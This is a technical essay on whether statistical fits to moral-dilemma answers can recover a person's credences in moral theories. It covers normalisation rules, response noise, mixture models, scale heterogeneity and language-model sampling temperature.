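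Their second argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose a person knows nothing about how her credence will be divided among theories, and her credence in one theory rises slightly. The rise has some chance of changing her decision, and the change will be an improvement of some size by that theory's measure. They prove that, under some assumptions about her ignorance, only variance normalisation makes the expected improvement the same for every theory. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, and not the size of the improvement, the argument instead supports the rule that equalises the average gap between pairs of options. Variance normalisation is the only rule that both arguments can support, and they tentatively conclude that it is the best rule of this statistical kind.

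These arguments give an analyst less support than they may appear to, because they are about how a person should combine theories, and the analyst needs to know how the respondent actually combined them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree with one another about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, and they accept that the method may only be a fair way to proceed when there is no fact to discover. The respondent in the invented case treats a violation as equal to five lives. Standardising sets this value at 2.8, which gives a credence of 0.46 instead of 0.6. The result would be the same even if a perfectly rational person would have used 2.8.

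Variance normalisation also depends on the option set, though more subtly than range scaling does. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options, A to D, and two theories whose values each have a variance of 54. They then split option D into two versions with no morally relevant difference, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right. The variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory's values must be scaled down relative to the first's. The split wouldn't affect range scaling, because repeating a value doesn't change the highest or the lowest.

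They solve this by giving each option a size, so that two versions of D share the size of the original and the variance stays at 54. In a questionnaire, the size of an option is how often the researcher asks about it. If a tenth of the questions in the invented questionnaire include a violation, instead of half, the standard deviation of violations falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the weight on the lives theory rises from 0.46 to 0.59. If half the questions still include a violation but each number of lives from 1 to 20 appears equally often, the weight is 0.78. The respondent's credence is 0.6 in every version.

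To avoid this, an analyst would need a measure, independent of the questionnaire, of how common each kind of option is. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign to facing various options before considering any evidence. It is hard to see how anyone would estimate that from answers to dilemmas. In their article, the three also favour normalising across all the decisions a person might face, partly to avoid circles. But in their book with Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord tentatively favour normalising within each decision, partly because people can do it.

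### Changing the scale between decisions

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that a rule which rescales theories for each decision can make a person do worse on every theory she takes seriously. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in each of two theories. She is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. If the paper supports the first theory, she will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If it supports the second theory, she will face the same choice with the two theories' values swapped.

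| What the paper supports | Risky option: first theory, second theory | Safe option: first theory, second theory |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Second theory | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

Whichever theory the paper supports, taking the risk gains 1 on that theory and loses 3 on the other. But with only two options, both range scaling and variance normalisation make the gain and the loss equal, so she follows the theory in which she has more credence and takes the risk. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper will support it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on the second, whereas always playing safe would have given her 4 on both.

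The argument is powerful because it never compares one theory's units with the other's. It also applies to rules that don't use scales, such as following the theory one believes most, which Gustafsson had earlier defended with Olle Torpman. Some readers may find it odd that her future options depend on what she learns, so Gustafsson gives a longer example in which they don't. In that example, the rescaling plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for playing safe.

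One reply is that she should form a plan before reading the paper and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this would require her to ignore new moral evidence, and that there is no reason why a plan from one moment should govern all later ones. Another reply is to normalise over every possible option. But total utilitarianism has no best possible option, since a world can always contain more happiness, and the variance of its values may be undefined too. Assigning each option a prior probability can make the variance finite. Gustafsson doubts that what a person should do now can depend on the priors she once had, and he agrees with Marcus Pivato that adding these probabilities is ad hoc.

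A person who maximises expected choiceworthiness with the same k throughout avoids this trap, even if she picked k arbitrarily. Analysts therefore have a practical reason to fix their units once and keep them. If they standardise each new batch of questions separately, they assume a different k for each batch, and a respondent whose views are stable will seem to change her credences. But consistency does not show which k to use. All four rows of the first table pass Gustafsson's test, though their weights range from 0.23 to 0.86.

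### Comparisons from shared content

Scaling rules look only at the pattern of a theory's numbers. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks at what the theories are about. Clara is sure that pleasure matters and unsure whether beauty does. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure counts, and 1 − p in a theory on which both count. Tarsney defines a unit of beauty as the amount that is worth one unit of pleasure on the second theory. If Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, it is worth the same on both theories, so the expected value of an option is

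pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

A softmax fitted to Clara's choices would therefore have a coefficient of β on pleasure and β × (1 − p) on beauty. Her credence in the second theory, the one that values beauty, is the beauty coefficient divided by the pleasure coefficient. If the coefficients are 0.5 on pleasure and 0.2 on beauty, that credence is 0.4. Dividing the beauty coefficient by the sum of the two would give 0.29, which isn't her credence in either theory, because both theories value pleasure. So the usual way of normalising can give the wrong answer even when the comparison between the theories is settled.

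The method also requires the analyst to know what the second theory implies about the value of beauty. Suppose the rules theory in the invented case counted lives exactly as the lives theory does and added a penalty of r lives for each violation. The fitted coefficients would then imply that her credence in the rules theory, multiplied by r, is 3.33. If the theory sets r at 10, her credence in it is 0.33. If r is unknown, the analyst again learns only the product of r and her credence.

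The content that two theories share sometimes narrows the comparison between their units without settling it. In Tarsney's example, Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of people above it. As with prioritarianism, it may be unclear whether the second theory adds weight to the worse off or takes it away from the better off. But it plausibly gives the worse off at least as much weight as utilitarianism does, and the better off no more. Suppose a fit shows that Simone gives well-being 1.5 times as much weight below the threshold as above it. Her credence in utilitarianism is then 0.33 if the second theory only takes weight away and 0.50 if it only adds weight, so a report of the fit should give that interval.

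Theories can also share a rule about risk. Tarsney imagines David, who is certain that an absolute prohibition applies whenever an act is more than 50% likely to violate it. David must decide whether to kill a man who threatens ten people but may be innocent, and he doesn't know whether killing innocent threats is forbidden. His rule naturally extends to this case: he must hold back if the probability that the man is innocent, multiplied by his credence in the stricter theory, which forbids killing innocent threats, exceeds 0.5. An additive softmax is the wrong model for David because his answers should switch at a threshold. If they switch when the man is 80% likely to be innocent, his credence in the stricter theory is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

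Tarsney mainly argues that comparisons are possible in some cases, so their difficulty elsewhere is no reason to abandon them altogether. He admits that groups of comparable theories may be few and small, and he offers no general way to compare utilitarianism with an absolute ban on killing. For such pairs, he suggests that people might weigh theories within each group and then follow the group they find more plausible. If someone did this, her answers would show which group she favoured but not how strongly, so no choice of units would turn her coefficients into credences.

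### If there is no comparison to find

For sceptics such as Gracely and Hedden, the four weights in the first table describe the respondent equally well, and none is a credence. A sceptic can still accept her rate of exchange, which is 3.33 lives per violation in every row, as a fact about her behaviour.

In *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) argues that how far a sceptic about comparing value between theories should go depends partly on the person who is uncertain. One of his characters doesn't know whether to eat fish because he can't choose between the views of Peter Singer and W. D. Ross. The character separately finds a function that represents Singer's view and one that represents Ross's. Adding them together would be a mistake, because there is no reason to think they use the same unit. An analyst who writes a separate utility function for each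 theory is in a similar position.

Another of Aboodi's characters, Inti, is uncertain because her own intuitions conflict, and she constructs both hypotheses herself. If animals' suffering hardly matters, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it is worth −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, avoiding the fish is still worth −1 in the same unit, but eating it is worth −6. With credence 0.5 in each hypothesis, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it −1. Her comparison is justified because she kept one unit in mind throughout. If Aboodi is right, a justified k can exist for some respondents, but it comes from how they think about the problem, so an analyst can't supply it by rescaling a predictor.

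Gustafsson raises a difficulty even for those who believe in a universal scale of moral value. There could then be two versions of utilitarianism that agree about every choice but differ in that everything matters twice as much on the second. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so a person's division of credence between them would be arbitrary. In a fit, doubling the strength of a theory and halving its odds against a rival leaves the ratio of the coefficients unchanged, so the uncertainty about k becomes uncertainty about which version of the theory the respondent believes.

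### How much the coding matters in the Moral Machine models

The models in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* show how large these effects can be with real data. In the utilitarian model, the value of saving a group of pedestrians is

V = u₁l₁ + u₂l₂ + …

where l₁ is the number of characters of the first type in the group, such as men or dogs, and u₁ is the fitted utility of one of them. The rule-based model, which the researchers call deontological, has the same shape:

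V = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is 1 if the first principle applies to that group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ₁ is the fitted strength of the principle. The hybrid model adds the two sums. Lives therefore enter as head counts, but a principle counts only once per group, so four pedestrians crossing illegally incur the same penalty as one.

The following calculation concerns the interpretation of the coefficients as credences. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths never propose this interpretation for either kind of coefficient, and their predictions and accuracy scores do not depend on the units.

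They also fitted an expanded hybrid model that includes interactions between features. Its coefficients are 0.692 for a man and 0.950 for the crossing signal, which records whether pedestrians are crossing legally. If a reader ignored the interactions and normalised these two numbers to find people's credence in utilitarianism as opposed to a rule about obeying signals, the result would depend on which characters served as the unit.

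| Unit of the utilitarian part | Coefficient | Weight on utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| One dog | 0.152 | 0.14 |
| One man | 0.692 | 0.42 |
| One girl | 1.291 | 0.58 |
| Four men | 2.768 | 0.74 |

Sampling error is tiny by comparison. The model's reported uncertainty about the two coefficients implies a standard error of about 0.003 for the weight of 0.42. The coding of a yes-or-no variable also affects the weight. Changing its values from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the gap between them and halves the coefficient. Recoding the crossing signal this way would by itself raise the weight based on one man from 0.42 to 0.59.

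The researchers also had to decide which predictors counted as principles. To improve the hybrid model, they added several principles that they classed as deontological, including one that favours the larger group. That principle has a coefficient of 0.800 in their final model, while one additional man contributes 0.339 through the head count. This reasonably captures how people respond to which group is larger as well as to its exact size. But adding up the two kinds of coefficient to estimate credences would count part of people's desire to save more lives as belief in deontology.

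Units can also affect the predictions if the fitting method pulls coefficients towards zero. Before fitting the expanded model, the researchers gave every coefficient a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the invented respondent, a coefficient of 0.3 per life would be three standard deviations from zero, and the equivalent 1.5 per five lives would be fifteen, so the prior would pull the second towards zero much more strongly. With millions of judgments this makes almost no difference. With twenty answers from one person, an analyst who counted lives in fives would probably conclude that the person cared less about them than an analyst who counted them singly would.

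## What response noise does to the weight

Choosing units changes only the factor k in the product βck. The inverse temperature β raises a separate problem, because choice data determine only the product of β and the utility scale. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere made this point to marketing researchers in 1993. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, makes the same point about softmax policies, in which an AI agent picks actions with probabilities that rise with their expected reward. Pitis concludes that nobody can say which temperature is right without first fixing the scale of the rewards.

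Analysts therefore settle the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which is about adapting AI models to individual users, makes the weights sum to 1, so the inverse temperature is the sum of the coefficients. The respondent in the invented case has coefficients of 0.3 per life and 1.0 per violation, which gives weights of 0.23 and 0.77 and an inverse temperature of 1.3. This differs from her true β of 0.5 because the two figures apply to utilities in different units. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards together with each rater's reliability, instead scales the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1.

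These conventions are harmless as long as readers know about them. Treating a guessed temperature as fact is riskier. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) warns that a wrong temperature puts all the inferred rewards on the wrong scale.

### Noise shared by every answer

In a single softmax, noise that affects every answer equally cancels out of the normalised weight. Suppose the respondent answers the same questions again when she is tired, and her β falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Her coefficients halve to 0.15 per life and 0.5 per violation. She now breaks the rule to save ten people with probability 0.73 instead of 0.88. She is still indifferent at three and a third lives, and the normalised weight on the lives theory is still 0.23.

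The analyst can read the ratio from the respondent's choices even if the curve isn't logistic, as long as it passes through one half where the options are equally good. The respondent will then break the rule half the time at three and a third lives, and that point gives the ratio. Pitis derives the softmax from axioms about how an agent should choose, but the proof needs at least three options. With two, other rising curves satisfy the same condition on choice probabilities, so there is no special reason to expect yes-or-no answers to follow the logistic curve.

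Noise makes the ratio harder to estimate. If the questions involve one, two, five and ten lives equally often, the analyst needs about 3.6 times as many answers from the tired respondent to estimate the ratio with the same precision.

### Sampling temperature in language models

Language models provide an exact case of shared noise, because the user can set it. To produce a one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), a model gives every possible token a number called a logit. The software divides the logits by a sampling temperature T and applies a softmax, so the log odds of answer A over answer B are

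(logit of A − logit of B) / T

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats this as the economists' logit model, with the logits as utilities and T as the scale of the random part. Halving T doubles the log odds on every question, so it also doubles every coefficient.

Suppose a language model's answers at T = 1 match those of the invented respondent. At T = 0.5 the coefficients double to 0.6 per life and 2.0 per violation. The probability of breaking the rule rises from 0.88 to 0.98 for ten lives and falls from 0.33 to 0.20 for one life, but the weight on the lives theory stays at 0.23. At T = 0 the model always gives the answer with the higher logit. It would keep the rule for three lives and break it for four, so the analyst would learn only that one violation counts as much as between three and four lives.

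Researchers with access to the logits don't need to repeat an experiment at each temperature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asks models for ratings from 0 to 5 and calculates the probability of each rating at any temperature from a single set of logits.

Experiments with sampled answers mostly agree with the algebra. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranks 15 countries by the preferences of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. At each of five temperatures below 1, the countries moved an average of at most 0.54 places from their ranks at T = 1. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates willingness to pay, the ratio of an attribute's coefficient to the price coefficient. The ratios at T = 0 were generally similar to those at T = 0.7, although the spread between runs at 0.7 varied a lot from model to model.

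The doubling is exact for log odds, but not always for coefficients fitted to sampled answers. If the logits also depend on something the fit leaves out, such as the wording of the question, lowering T doesn't remove that variation, and the coefficients grow by less than a factor of two. No simple rule holds for a model that reasons before it answers, because T then affects every token of the reasoning.

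*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) provides evidence that fitted noise comes from more than the sampling temperature. The researchers sampled answers from two models at T = 1 and recovered effective temperatures of 1.00 and 0.90. A second scale parameter, which relates a model's moral stance to the gap between its logits, was between 0.27 and 0.30 for the same models. It fell by about half when the researchers switched on reasoning.

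### Noise in a mixture

In a mixture, β does not cancel. Consider a new respondent who follows one theory at a time, and who must decide whether to break one rule to save one life. In their own units, the lives theory favours breaking the rule by 1 and the rules theory favours keeping it by 1. Let π be the share of her answers that follow the lives theory, and let s = logistic(β) be the probability that she gives the verdict of whichever theory she is following. She breaks the rule if she follows the lives theory correctly or the rules theory incorrectly, so

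P = πs + (1 − π)(1 − s)

Solving for the share gives

π = (P − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1)

Suppose she breaks the rule in 65.2% of her answers. The share then depends on the β that the analyst assumes.

| Assumed β | Probability of giving the theory's verdict (s) | Share for the lives theory (π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

All three rows fit her answers perfectly. With no noise the share would be 0.652, and with β = 0.63 it would be 1, meaning that she always follows the lives theory and keeps the rule only by mistake. Asking her more questions of this kind would make the 65.2% figure more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of shares.

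An analyst who leaves β at 1 can therefore report a share that depends on an irrelevant setting, such as a language model's sampling temperature T. If the model breaks the rule with probability 0.60 at T = 1, the formula gives a share of 0.72. At T = 0.5 the probability rises to 0.69 and the share to 0.92. At T = 0.25 the probability is 0.84, and no share between 0 and 1 fits.

Questions on which the theories agree help to estimate β. Suppose that keeping the rule would also save one more life, so that both theories favour keeping it by 1. The respondent then keeps it with probability s whichever theory she follows, so the share drops out of the formula. In 100 such questions she would keep the rule, on average, about 73 times if β is 1, 88 times if it is 2 and 98 times if it is 4. If she keeps it 88 times, the best estimate of β is about 2 and the share is about 0.70.

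This calculation assumes that she is equally noisy under both theories. If each theory has its own β, the two figures, 0.88 where the theories agree and 0.652 where they conflict, fit any share from 0.53 to 0.77. Adding questions on which only the lives theory has a view doesn't narrow this range, because if the stakes are the same size, her probability of choosing the option that saves more lives is halfway between 0.88 and 0.652 whatever the share is.

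Varying the stakes helps. If breaking one rule would save ten lives, she will almost never make a mistake when following the lives theory. She therefore keeps the rule only when she follows the rules theory correctly, which has probability (1 − π)s₂, where s₂ is her accuracy under the rules theory. If she keeps the rule in 26.4% of these questions, then (1 − π)s₂ = 0.264. The difference between the two earlier figures equals (1 − π)(2s₂ − 1), which is 0.228 before rounding. Doubling 0.264 and subtracting 0.228 gives 1 − π = 0.30, so the share π is 0.70. The calculation depends on her making no errors that persist however many lives are at stake, such as pressing the wrong button.

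### Noise that varies between questions, theories or people

If noise differs between types of question, it can bias even the ratio of coefficients in a single softmax. Suppose the original respondent completes a questionnaire that never sets lives against rules. Half the questions ask whether to save more people or fewer, and half ask whether to break one rule or none. She finds the numbers easy to compare, so her β is 1 on those questions, but the rule questions confuse her, so her β on them is 0.25. Her coefficients are then 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 per life and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 per violation.

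The analyst fits a weight of 0.55 on the lives theory instead of 0.23, and concludes that a violation offsets 0.83 lives instead of 3.33. A few questions that set lives against rules would expose the error, because the same noise affects both considerations within one question.

*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes an experiment in which one person repeatedly picked the redder of two boxes on a screen. According to the paper, decisive choices enlarge the coefficients, which can mislead researchers who compare groups but causes no trouble within a single model. The claim about single models holds only if all the questions in the model are equally noisy, but the paper reports that a given difference in colour was easier to see between redder boxes.

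In a mixture, the noise may differ between theories. Suppose someone follows each theory half the time, with β = 4 for the lives theory and β = 1 for the rules theory. On one-life questions she breaks the rule 63% of the time, and where the theories agree she gives their verdict 86% of the time. An analyst who assumes one β for both theories would estimate the lives theory's share as 0.68 instead of 0.50, because her frequent mistakes under the rules theory look like answers that follow the lives theory.

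People also differ in how noisily they answer. Suppose one person has coefficients of 0.8 per life and 0.2 per violation, and another, who is half as consistent, has 0.1 and 0.4. Their normalised weights on the lives theory are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.50. But averaging the coefficients first gives 0.45 and 0.30, for a weight of 0.60. Fitting a single softmax to both people's answers gives about the same result if the stakes are small. If the second person were instead twice as consistent as the first, averaging the coefficients would give a weight of 0.40.

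Some methods for learning from human ratings deliberately give consistent people more influence. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several that fit a separate noise level for each annotator, so that someone who answers nearly at random has almost no effect. This makes sense if the question has a known kind of right answer and inconsistency is a sign of carelessness. It is harder to defend in a survey of moral views, where it counts a steady respondent's answers more than a hesitant one's. Researchers also cannot simply remove a few bad respondents. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that inconsistency varies continuously between annotators, with no gap between good and bad ones.

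With more than two options, similar options may also share noise, but the standard softmax assumes that each option's noise is independent. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among ten paraphrases of one reply and a single different reply, all equally good. The softmax gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability. Suppose a dilemma offers two trivially different ways to break the rule, and the invented respondent treats them as one option. The standard softmax predicts that the duplicate will attract extra answers. Because it doesn't, fitting the softmax would raise the violation coefficient from 1.0 to 1.69 and lower the weight on the lives theory from 0.23 to 0.15.

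### Noise as a common unit

Separate noise levels solve some of these problems but introduce a new unit. By default, a latent class program sets the random error to the same size in every class, so it expresses each class's utilities in units of that class's own error. The coefficients in the Dutch road-policy study are of this kind. The same happens when an analyst fits the theories in a mixture separately. For the person with a β of 4 under the lives theory and 1 under the rules theory, a life is worth 4 units and a violation is worth 1. Adding the two theories' values then treats a violation as a quarter of a death. She never compared the two, and the ratio reflects only how steadily she applied each theory.

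Some economists have proposed a unit like this on purpose. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth suggested that the smallest increases in pleasure people can perceive should count equally, whoever experiences them. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes his project of making utilitarianism an exact science based on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the measurement of sensation.

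Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect with a fixed probability, usually 75%, a *just noticeable difference*. A probability of 75% corresponds to log odds of 1.1. The invented respondent's log odds change by 0.3 per life, so a just noticeable difference is 3.7 lives, and a violation is worth 0.91 just noticeable differences. Someone with the same values but twice the β has a just noticeable difference of 1.8 lives, so the same rescue contains twice as many just noticeable differences. If the threshold were 90%, the just noticeable difference would double for both people, and the first person's would still be twice the second's.

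Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive Edgeworth's proposal from the axiom of Consistency. Under this axiom, if a change affects only one person's consumption, society should prefer it when that person does, and should be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. They prove that social welfare must then be a sum of individual utilities, each divided by that person's just noticeable difference, at least when utilities change in whole noticeable steps.

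Their examples are appealing. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between the car and the door, while another driver would not, so the rule gives the disabled driver the nearer parking space. A rich person notices an extra $100 less than a poor person does, which supports progressive taxation. The rule needs no evidence beyond people's choices. For moral theories, it would also have an advantage over range scaling and variance normalisation, because the number of noticeable steps between two options doesn't depend on which other questions are in the survey.

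Argenziano and Gilboa also describe a case in which the rule seems unfair. Given an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one, the rule gives the excellent bottle to a connoisseur who can tell them apart and the ordinary one to a person who can't. But the connoisseur may have learned to tell them apart only by being rich enough to afford good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that a fuller model would cover several periods. Society might then give the less experienced drinker some of the good wine now, so that both people could appreciate it later.

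Ng, who derived a similar rule in 1975, objects that Consistency is convincing only if people care solely about their own consumption and there are no public goods. He would hold other people's utilities fixed instead of their consumption. Ng also points out that Argenziano and Gilboa's "weighted" sum equals an unweighted sum of everyone's utility measured in noticeable steps. Whether consistent people receive extra weight therefore depends on the unit in which their utilities were originally measured.

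The proposal is much weaker as a way to compare moral theories. The disabled driver is sensitive to distance because distance matters more to her. But a respondent may apply one theory more consistently than another because she has more practice with it or because its questions are easier to read. She may also answer erratically because she is torn rather than because little is at stake. On the lives theory, six deaths are worse than five even if her answers barely distinguish them.

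Sampling temperature illustrates the difficulty. Halving a language model's temperature doubles the number of noticeable steps between any two options, but that doesn't mean human lives have become twice as valuable according to the theory.

### Separating noise from values

If one group's coefficients are all half the size of another's, the first group's responses may be noisier, or everything in the questions may matter less to its members. Econometricians have disagreed about whether they can use a model to distinguish these two explanations.

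In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) proposed a model in which people can differ in both tastes and scale. In the simplest version, each person has her own tastes, and a personal scale factor multiplies all of her coefficients. The researchers compared models with such a factor to an ordinary mixed logit, in which coefficients are normally distributed across people, using ten data sets on choices that included medical procedures, mobile phones and holidays. Models with a personal scale factor scored better on the Bayesian information criterion in all ten. They also better described people who nearly always choose by a single attribute and people who choose almost at random.

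Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in noise but deny that these models can measure those differences. Only the product of each person's scale and tastes can be estimated from the data. An ordinary mixed logit already allows for differences in scale if it lets the coefficients be correlated, since a noisy person has small coefficients throughout. Multiplying by a random scale factor also changes the shape of the distribution of coefficients, so the model may fit better for that reason alone.

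They tested this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in travel time and cost. With normally distributed, correlated coefficients, adding a scale factor raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 307. When they gave every random term a lognormal distribution instead, the gain fell to about 3. A product of lognormals is also lognormal, so the scale factor could no longer change the shape of the coefficients' distribution. In this dataset, most of the apparent evidence for differences in noise therefore came from the shape of the distribution.

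The same data show that an assumption about noise can change a ratio. In a logit where everyone had the same coefficients, an hour of travel time was worth 37.91 kroner. When Hess and Rose let people differ in noise but not in relative tastes, the model fit much better and the value fell to 8.65 kroner. An analyst of moral judgments who made the same change could see a similar shift in the number of lives that offset one violation.

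Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the criticism to latent class models that add separate classes for noise. In one of their examples, buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, but some who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates. Differences in noise also make the two coefficients rise and fall together. An estimated correlation of 0.3 between the coefficients would be the net effect of all three tendencies, and researchers can't tell from the data how much each contributes.

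This argument seems decisive for models that rely only on unexplained variation between people. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in noise alone has the same observable effect as scaling all of a person's utility weights up or down together. Their model can still be useful for prediction, but a better fit doesn't show that people differ in noise rather than values.

Even a correct fit can mislead if the analyst reports it for only one group. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two samples of 5,000 people. The first sample cared about four attributes, while the second cared about only two and responded more noisily. A standard test did not reject the hypothesis that the samples had the same preferences and differed only in noise (p = 0.9995). On that hypothesis, the first sample's coefficients were 3.16 times the second's. All four attributes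 were statistically significant with the first sample as the baseline, but only two were with the second. An analyst who reported only the first version would have concluded that everyone cared about all four.

Davis and colleagues also reanalysed a survey of 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations, who had picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring marine management areas. The model put 25% of the respondents in a consistent class and 75% in an erratic class. It also allowed the noise to differ between choices of the most important reason ("best") and the least important ("worst"). The researchers reported the same fit four ways, each time setting the scale to 1 for a different combination of class and choice type.

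| Scale set to 1 for | Coefficient on reason 5 | Reasons that differ significantly from reason 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choices, consistent class | 1.296 | 4, 5 and 7 |
| Worst choices, consistent class | 0.084 | 7 |
| Best choices, erratic class | 0.022 | 7 |
| Worst choices, erratic class | 0.001 | None |

All four versions have the same log-likelihood, −855.25. The statistical significance of the reasons changes because converting the coefficients from one baseline to another means multiplying them by an uncertain scale factor. If the scale factor were known exactly, each coefficient and its standard error would change in proportion, and the significance would stay the same. Only a quarter of the fishers were choosing systematically enough to be described as having clear views about several reasons, which is how the first row makes the group look.

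Davis, Burton and Kragt (2019), in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, give examples of published papers that made this mistake. In their earlier paper, they recommend reporting the scale factor and rescaled coefficients for every group. In a study of moral judgments, this would show whether a weight attributed to everyone was detectable only in the answers of the most consistent respondents.

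## Whether any part of the fit is a credence

Suppose the analyst has dealt with noise correctly and found the invented respondent's coefficients, 0.3 per life and 1.0 per violation. Whether these numbers contain her credence of 0.6 depends on how she arrived at her answers, and the analyst can't observe that.

### When a normalised coefficient equals a credence

Each coefficient is βck, so a normalised coefficient equals the credence c only if β and k are the same for every theory.

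The analyst has to know the comparison factors from a source other than the fit and write each theory's values in matching units. For this respondent, the unit of the lives theory would have to be five lives. Sometimes the content that two theories share supplies the factors, as in Tarsney's examples, but there is no agreed way to find them for utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing.

For the fitted weight to be a credence, the respondent has to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If she followed whichever theory she believed most, a credence of 0.6 in the lives theory would lead her to break the rule every time, apart from slips. The fitted weight on that theory would then be close to 1.

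Her noise has to be unrelated to the theories, so questions about rules must not confuse her more than questions about numbers do.

The analyst's list of theories also has to be complete. Suppose the respondent has credence 0.48 in the lives theory, 0.32 in the rules theory and 0.20 in the view that nothing matters morally. That last view gives every option the same value, so it doesn't affect her choices. With the right units, the normalised weight on the lives theory would be 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. This is her credence in the lives theory on the assumption that one of the two fitted theories is true, and it is higher than her actual credence.

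### Whether people add up conflicting values

Experiments can test the assumption that people maximise a weighted sum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested it for conflicts between groups of people. They asked American adults to pick the best compromise among three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals would cut the average cost of a medical visit by the amounts below.

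| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the benefits favours proposal two. Multiplying them, a rule from John Nash's work on bargaining, favours proposal three, because a product is small if any group gets very little. The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the two rules favoured different proposals. Participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the largest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the largest sum in 37. Charts made the difference larger. One chart displayed each proposal's sum as an area, which should have led more participants to choose the largest sum, but those who saw only that chart still chose the largest product in 165 answers and the largest sum in 26.

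These participants were dividing benefits among people, who, unlike moral theories, can complain of unfair treatment. So a person might protect the worst-off group and still add up the values of rival theories. Moore and colleagues point out that the same formulas could describe conflicts within one person, but that the assumptions behind them might not hold there. Their results are a good reason not to assume a weighted sum, but they don't show how people combine theories.

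Suppose a respondent did combine theories by multiplying their values together, each raised to the power of her credence in that theory. She would rank options just as if she had added up credence × log(value). Multiplying one theory's unit by ten would then add the same amount to every option's total, so her choices would stay the same. The comparison factors would therefore not affect the coefficients, and an analyst who fitted coefficients to the logarithms could normalise them to get her credences.

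However, the product rule needs a zero point for each theory. If the analyst added $100 to every benefit in the table, proposal two would have the larger product, 4,080,501 to 3,442,951. The zero point of a moral theory's scale is usually as arbitrary as its unit, so an analyst who adopted the product rule would replace one unsupported assumption with another.

Existing data may not settle which rule people use. Moore and colleagues estimated that the sum and the product would favour different options in only 89 of 12,600 Moral Machine cases, and in about 15% of cases in a dataset of everyday dilemmas and the values relevant to them. An additive model could therefore predict Moral Machine answers well even if nobody used an additive rule.

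### When a mixture share equals a credence

A mixture share needs neither comparison factors nor a weighted sum. It equals a credence if the respondent follows one theory at a time, each with a frequency equal to her credence in it.

In guessing games, people often match their guesses to the probabilities, which psychologists call probability matching. If a light comes on in 60% of trials, many people guess "on" about 60% of the time. They are then right in 52% of trials (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but would be right in 60% if they always guessed "on". If a respondent treated moral theories in the same way, the share of her answers that followed a theory would equal her credence in it. But a share of 0.6 could also come from someone who follows whichever theory her mood or the wording of the question brings to mind. And someone who always follows the theory she believes most has a share of 1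 for that theory, whether her credence in it is 0.6 or 0.99.

Population shares are even less like credences. Suppose everyone follows the theory they believe most. If 60% of people have credence 0.51 in the lives theory and the rest have credence 0.05, the lives theory's share is 0.60, but the average credence in it is 0.33. Martinho and colleagues adopt a definition that makes their shares credences, but the figures then don't describe how confident anyone is.

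### When the stakes depend on what is true

The analyst's trouble with coefficients is an instance of a general problem in decision theory. Economists usually try to infer people's beliefs from how they bet, and Baccelli (2015) explains how this can go wrong in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* In one example, a political expert believes that a certain candidate will win her country's election, but she has no interest in betting on him because his victory would be such a disaster to her that no payoff would matter. A stranger who relied on her bets would be misled about the result.

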